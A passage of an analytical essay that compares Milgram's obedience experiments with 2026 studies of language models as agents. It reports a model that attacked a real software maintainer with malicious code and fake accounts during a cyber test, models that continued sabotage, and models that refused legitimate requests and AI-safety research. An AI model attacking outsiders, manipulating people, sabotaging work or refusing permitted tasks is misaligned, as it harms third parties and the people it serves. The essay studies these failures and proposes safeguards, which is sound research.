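*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a 2026 preprint, studied the same conflict in medicine. The researchers collected about 10.1 million decisions from 20 models, including closed models and models adapted for clinical use. Some cases were invented and offered a safe and an unsafe option. Others used real recommendations for patients leaving hospital, to which the researchers added contradictory, unsafe requests.

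Each case had a neutral version and six versions with social pressure: authority, transfer of responsibility, urgency, threat, conformity and depersonalisation. Some prompts also included a short safety reminder. *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the study, gives the reminder's wording as "verify or escalate if unsafe".

| Cases | Harmful decisions without the reminder | Harmful decisions with the reminder |
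|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Real discharge cases | 46.6% | 24.5% |

Appeals to authority and offers to take responsibility produced the most harmful decisions, and the neutral version produced the fewest. The reminder lowered the rates but didn't change this order. The effect of transferred responsibility resembles the case of Fred Prozi, who continued once the experimenter had accepted responsibility for the learner. This doesn't show that models enter anything like Milgram's agentic state, since they could have learned from human writing that people tend to comply when someone else accepts responsibility.

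Not all of these harmful decisions were obedience, because a model can also choose an unsafe treatment by mistake. The effect of pressure is therefore the difference between the 16.6 percent and the rate in the neutral version. The reminder gave the model something to do other than comply, but it also hinted that the order might be unsafe, and either could have reduced the harm. Ross's button is hard to interpret for the same reason.

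Two other projects from 2026 studied deference in similar settings. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports that models cast as subordinates were more likely to follow unsafe requests from superiors. The computer scientist Anvesh Rao Vijjini attributes this to models copying real human conversations. *ClinAuth*, a test for medical models that work in a hierarchy, also covers harm that a model permits by staying silent. Such silence is closer to Milgram's non-trigger condition, where participants let someone else press the switches, than to the baseline.

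### Recognised experiments and role-play

Orne and Holland objected that participants could sense nobody was in real danger. This objection is stronger for a language model, because its training text may have included a full account of the experiment, including the fact that the shocks were fake. Pihlakas and Dagohoy kept a memory test, a series of shocks and the exact wording of Milgram's most famous prod, which would make their version easy for a model to recognise.

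A model that recognizes the experiment might refuse because accounts of it present refusal as the right answer. Or it might press every button because those accounts also report that most people did, or because nobody was actually shocked. The obedience rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how the model would respond to an unfamiliar order at work.

A model may also treat the session as fiction without recognising Milgram. It has a character's name and a part to play, and "PRESSED" is only a word. If so, continuing to press shows only that it is willing to continue a story. But a model used as an agent to carry out tasks through other software also acts by writing text. The command that deletes a file or orders a drug may look much the same to it in a test as in real use. If it cannot tell a test from real use, it faces the same problem as the man in Milgram's intimate relationships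 condition, who doubted the shocks but would not risk his friend's safety on that doubt.

Comparisons between conditions are more informative than any single rate, as they were for participants who doubted the shocks. DeepSeek-V3 received the same recognisable story whether or not its comments stayed in view, so recognition alone cannot explain why it reached the last button in 18 runs in one condition and none in the other. Recognition could still have contributed if the model's comments named the experiment, because deleting them would also have removed that reminder. The researchers have published the transcripts, so readers can check whether the comments did so.

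The submersion story by Aher and colleagues changed the setting of Milgram's experiment but still had an experimenter, a victim and a punishment button. A better test would hide the experiment's structure inside ordinary work. A manager could tell a model that collects debts to send a customer slightly harsher messages each day, while the customer first complains and later asks for all contact to stop. Other runs could use the same messages but tell the model that this is an obedience experiment. If refusal rates differed between the two versions, recognizing the experiment would affect refusal, and the disguised version would be the better guide to how models behave in real use.

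Anthropic (2026) tested newer models, including the closed models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in simulations that do not copy Milgram's experiment. The researchers were deliberately looking for serious misconduct by models working as agents, so their results do not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. The simulations also address a different failure from obedience. Anthropic cites a real case in which an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer to make him reverse his decision to reject its code. In a test of obedience, someone would order the attack and the researchers would count how often the model refused.

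## Which conditions could be built into the training or use of an AI system

Most of Milgram's conditions have a rough counterpart in software. Developers can tell a model who will be affected by its work, give a second person the right to stop it, let it return a task unfinished, or have other models work alongside it. Researchers have tested some of these measures, but the only support for the others is their resemblance to Milgram's experiments. Researchers have most directly tested giving the model information about the victim, which did not change the behavior of the model that prompted the research.

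### Telling a model who will be hurt

The test followed an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was measuring how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

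Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if the testers had made them up. If that mistake caused the attack, correcting it should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the incident without an internet connection:

1. During long tasks, software condenses the model's record of its work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.
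2. They replaced wording that described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a second program made up realistic responses to its commands.
4. Separately, they asked the model at the same point whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm a real person.

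With about four of the additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task with all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 runs (95 percent confidence interval 87 to 100 percent).

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depended on what the researchers asked them. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

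Mythos 5 treated its doubts that the maintainer was real as a reason to continue, whereas the man in Milgram's experiment would not risk his friend's safety on his doubts about the shocks. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90 percent of answers, was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers' projects also contain one. Another, in 17 percent, was that a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. Orne and Holland thought that Milgram's participants reasoned similarly about Yale.

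All of these bad arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue, so the researchers suspect "motivated reasoning". Anthropic found a similar bias in separate incidents, where Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet.

The replay is better evidence about the effect of information than about the effect of closeness. Milgram's participants in the remote condition already knew a man was in the next room. Bringing him closer changed what they saw and heard of him, and let him see them. A better counterpart to this would be a maintainer who writes to the model and asks it to leave his project alone.

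Mythos 5 had also already worked at length on the plan it was about to carry out. Facts about the victim did not stop the attack at that point, but the same facts might have prevented it if given at the start. The attack rate was so high to begin with that a small weakening of the model's tendency to attack would not have been visible.

### Harm that nobody ordered

Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer without being told to, so the incident was not a case of obedience. Its behavior also differed from that of participants in Milgram's carte blanche condition, almost all of whom kept the shocks mild when nobody ordered stronger ones.

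The difference may lie in the task. According to Cyber Daily, AISI explained that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Milgram's participants could finish the session by pressing the lowest switch 30 times, so they could spare the learner and still complete the task. Mythos 5 apparently had no legitimate way to finish. Milgram never ran a fair human comparison, in which participants would be free to choose their actions but could reach their goal only by hurting someone.

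AISI had also not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that other parts of training work against it by favouring models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. They call their evidence indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5.

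The absence of a supervisor also has a different effect here, because it protects the victim only when the supervisor is the source of the harm. Obedience fell when Milgram's experimenter left the room because he had been the one pressing for more shocks. In the AISI test, a supervisor watching each step would probably have ended the attack. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute's security team noticed the problem through unusual data transfers out of its systems.

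To find out whether Mythos 5 was unusual, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
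| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero therefore doesn't measure refusal, and a more capable model with the same attitude might have attacked. Opus 4.8's rate is also an unreliable measure of refusal, because the model ran out of space for its working record in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often in longer runs.

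The newer Claude models look much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its commands were made up, so it may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt.

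### Someone entitled to say stop

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested the summary with all 16 additions plus a section directly telling Mythos 5 not to attack. The model continued its attack in three of 25 runs (interval 4 to 30 percent), compared with all 25 when it had only the facts.

This resembles Milgram's conflicting instructions condition, where all 20 participants stopped as soon as the experimenter told them to. In both cases, an order worked where the victim's situation had not. But the instruction to the model appeared in a summary of its own work, not in a message from a person, and the researchers note that limits on a task would normally come from whoever set it. They still find the three exceptions worrying. In one, the model reasoned about the contradictions in the summary and then resumed preparing the attack.

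Milgram's participants stopped when two experimenters of equal authority disagreed. AI developers try to prevent such ties by ranking the people who can instruct a model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains a "chain of command" for reconciling multiple instructions, and the October 2026 revision updates it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

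Anthropic has a similar document, which it calls Claude's constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should place the most trust in Anthropic, then in the businesses that build products on Claude, then in users, though not as a strict hierarchy. If a business gives Claude two conflicting instructions, one more permissive and one more cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one, much as Milgram's participants did when two experimenters gave conflicting orders.

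When instructors have different ranks, the higher-ranked one normally prevails. The nearest human case is the "experimenter becomes learner" condition, where most participants obeyed the experimenter who had kept his rank. A ranking makes a model more predictable and prevents a user from overriding a developer's safety rules. It also means that a junior person's objection to a senior person's order stops the work only if it persuades the model that the order crosses one of the firm boundaries, which apply no matter who gives the order.

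The October revision treats orders to stop as a special case. It added a principle that models should co-operate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models should also use judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to "human intent and oversight". It is less clear how a model should weigh its own judgement against human oversight in a hard case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases.

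Neither ranking includes the victim. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 attacked was not one of the people instructing it, just as Milgram's learner had no authority over the session. Someone with authority therefore has to speak up for the victim, as the more lenient of Milgram's two experimenters did.

One way to arrange this would be to keep the ranking for orders to proceed but let any of several people order a halt. Suppose that five people review a model's tasks independently, and that each would notice 40 percent of the harmful ones and mistakenly halt 2 percent of the harmless ones. (These figures are invented.) The shares of tasks that someone halts would be:

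harmful tasks: 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92 percent

harmless tasks: 1 − 0.98⁵ = 10 percent

Five mediocre reviewers would together catch nearly all of the harm, but they would also interrupt one harmless task in ten. That may be acceptable if a halt causes a short delay, but not if it ruins hours of work. The model would also need a way to identify who is speaking, since anyone can write "stop" on a web page that it reads.

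### Ways out that the software accepts

Ross thought Milgram's participants needed a button that ended the session. Such a button is easy to give a model, but the surrounding program has to recognise when the model uses it. In Pihlakas and Dagohoy's copy of Milgram's experiment, the program discarded refusals in the wrong format and asked again. A program could instead pause after an unreadable reply and pass it to a person or a second model that can tell a refusal from a formatting mistake. Simply ending the task would be too crude, because an unreadable reply is not always a refusal.

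A model also needs a record of its own objections. DeepSeek-V3 refused far more often when it could still see its earlier comments. Summaries can cause a similar problem. In the AISI incident, the original summaries described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the model's guess later looked to it like an established fact. Developers could require summaries to keep any doubts and objections, marked as such. They could easily test this by replaying the same task with and without those doubts and objections in the summary.

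The unsolvable tasks at AISI suggest that models need another kind of exit, in which a model that can't succeed within the rules can say so and the program accepts this as finished work. Other research suggests that failure itself can lead to misconduct. In a 2026 study by Sofroniew and colleagues, cited by Pihlakas and Dagohoy, strengthening the internal activity pattern that represents desperation made a model more likely to cheat on tasks where it kept failing tests. An accepted way to report failure might prevent some of this, but the replay did not include one, so its effect on Mythos 5 is unknown.

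The clinical study described earlier comes closest to measuring the effect of an objection channel. Its safety reminder reduced harmful decisions, but it was also a hint that something might be wrong. A cleaner test would tell every model about the danger and give only half of them someone to report it to. Claude's constitution already allows Claude to raise objections through legitimate channels and to decline tasks it considers unethical, but raising an objection is of little use if nobody reads it. Models may also leave a channel unused, as most students did with the reporting form in Bocchiaro's Dutch study.

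Some Claude models can also end a conversation, a feature Anthropic introduced in its chat application in August 2025 for rare cases of persistent abuse. It matches Ross's button more closely than any other measure in this section, because the model can leave without first winning an argument. But the user can immediately open a new conversation, so the feature protects a third party only if that conversation ends the same way. A participant who left Milgram's non-trigger condition would likewise have done little to protect the learner.

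### Training a model to stop partway

Milgram's participants found it hard to stop partly because they had already given the previous shock. A model trained mainly on completed tasks may also have difficulty stopping, because it has seen few examples of stopping partway. Developers could add examples in which an agent does half of a task, discovers that someone will be hurt, says so and stops. They could also include some in which the agent undoes what it has already done. In the AISI replays, models that stopped attacking typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place.

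We can only guess from the human experiments that training on examples of stopping partway would help. Researchers can test whether a model continues misconduct by giving it a record in which the misconduct has already begun. UK AISI did this with coding assistants in simulated safety research and reports that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Running the same test before and after the training would show whether it works.

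The training examples would have to vary widely. If refusal always came after an obvious warning, the model might learn to respond to the warning instead of the harm. It would then do well on tests that contain the same warning but badly elsewhere. Good test results are already hard to interpret because the newer Claude models suspect that they are being tested.

### Other models as peers

Refusing peers had one of the largest effects in Milgram's series. Companies increasingly have several models work on a task together, and it would be easy to add one that refuses. The idea that this would make the others refuse rests largely on analogy. The clinical study did test pressure to conform, but towards the unsafe choice, as in Milgram's group pressure to obey condition. This pressure produced fewer harmful decisions than appeals to authority did.

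The difficulty is that the other agents are often copies of the same model. When two strangers walked out of Milgram's experiment, the participant learned that other people also found it unacceptable. A copy has the same training and, if it has read the same material, will tend to make the same mistakes. Mythos 5 accidentally demonstrated the problem when it created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The accounts might have looked to him like several people who agreed, but they all expressed one model's view.

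Copies do not always act alike, though. In one condition DeepSeek-V3 pressed the last button in 18 of 30 runs and stopped earlier in the other 12. Suppose that two copies do the same task and that either can end it by refusing. If each goes to the end with probability *q*, the chance that both do is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

where ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated decisions to 1 for identical ones. For DeepSeek-V3, *q* is 0.6. With unrelated decisions, both copies would go to the end 36 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, they would do so 55 percent of the time, hardly better than one copy alone. Others could estimate the true correlation for that task from the published transcripts.

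A copy of a model is useless as a peer if the model nearly always behaves the same way. LFM2-24B almost never refused, so a second LFM2-24B would seldom provide an example of refusal. Kimi-K2.5 never went to the end of the experiment, so an example was unnecessary. Pairing the two would be more interesting, because LFM2-24B would be shown a refusal that it would almost never produce itself.

That would test the peer influence Milgram's experiments are famous for, as well as the value of a second chance to stop. If models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, a colleague's refusal might make the next refusal more likely, and a colleague's compliance might make it less likely. Copies of a model talking to each other may also reinforce each other's habits. Pihlakas and Dagohoy cite work by Jakkli and colleagues, who found that two copies of a model in open-ended conversation reliably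 fell into strange, repetitive loops that differed between models.

A good experiment would vary who the refusing peers are (copies, different models or people), how many refuse and when. In Burger's experiment, a peer who refused before the learner had asked for anything had no clear effect, so experimenters should test timing as carefully as the number of peers. They should also include harmless tasks, to find out whether a model also follows a colleague who is wrong to refuse.

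### When refusal is the wrong answer

All of these arrangements aim at more refusal, but more is not always better. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested whether models can tell rules that deserve to be followed from rules that do not. They had a model write 1,290 requests from people who wanted help getting round a rule. In some cases, kept as a control, the rule was fair. In the others there was a good reason to break it:

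- The body that imposed the rule had no right to do so.
- The rule itself was unjust, arbitrary or pointless.
- The rule was sound, but someone was applying it unfairly, for instance retroactively.
- The rule was valid, but the person had a compelling reason for an exception.

One request came from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. Others concerned landlords, employers, schools and housing associations. The researchers used automated checks to remove cases where a moderate, impartial reader would not immediately see the injustice, or where the request gave a model a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery.

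The researchers then collected answers from 18 model versions from seven families. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests that involved a rule not worth following, even when helping required no dangerous knowledge. In 57.5 percent of cases they addressed why the rule did not deserve compliance, but this often did not change what they did.

Mythos 5 said that an attack would hurt a real person and attacked anyway. These models could identify a rule as unfair but still refused to help anyone evade it. The errors are opposite, but in both cases the model's stated judgement had little effect on what it did. A developer who wants refusals to follow from judgement therefore has to measure both the judgement and the action, because a model that gives the right answer in conversation may not act on it.

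Blind refusal is also a form of deference, because a model that refuses to help someone get around a rule defers to the government, landlord or employer who made it. It resembles a participant in Milgram's experiments who will not help the learner out of his straps because the experimenter has forbidden it. A test that only counts refusals would record this deference as resistance to authority.

Some of these refusals may be more defensible than the researchers suggest. A model has only the user's account of a rule and cannot check it, and people who want help breaking a fair rule have reason to describe it as unfair. The cases were written so that a careful reader could judge them from the request alone, which is rarely possible in practice. The 75.4 percent refusal rate therefore needs to be compared with the rate for the fair rules in the control group. A model that refuses three-quarters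 of both kinds of request is not distinguishing fair rules from unfair ones, whereas refusing nearly every request to evade a fair rule would show that it makes some distinction.

Refusals can also hamper safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by models acting as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. In AISI's later tests, newer models refused such work substantially less often.

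A model should be judged by how well its refusals track harm, which a single refusal rate cannot show. A simple measure would be the share of harmful orders it refuses minus the share of legitimate requests it refuses. A model that refuses 90 percent of harmful orders and 75 percent of legitimate requests scores 15 points, while one that refuses 70 percent and 10 percent scores 60, although it refuses less of both. By this standard, the people who refused in Milgram's baseline did better than MiniMax-M2.5. They all refused after the learner had demanded to be let out, whereas the model usually refused before he had shown any pain.
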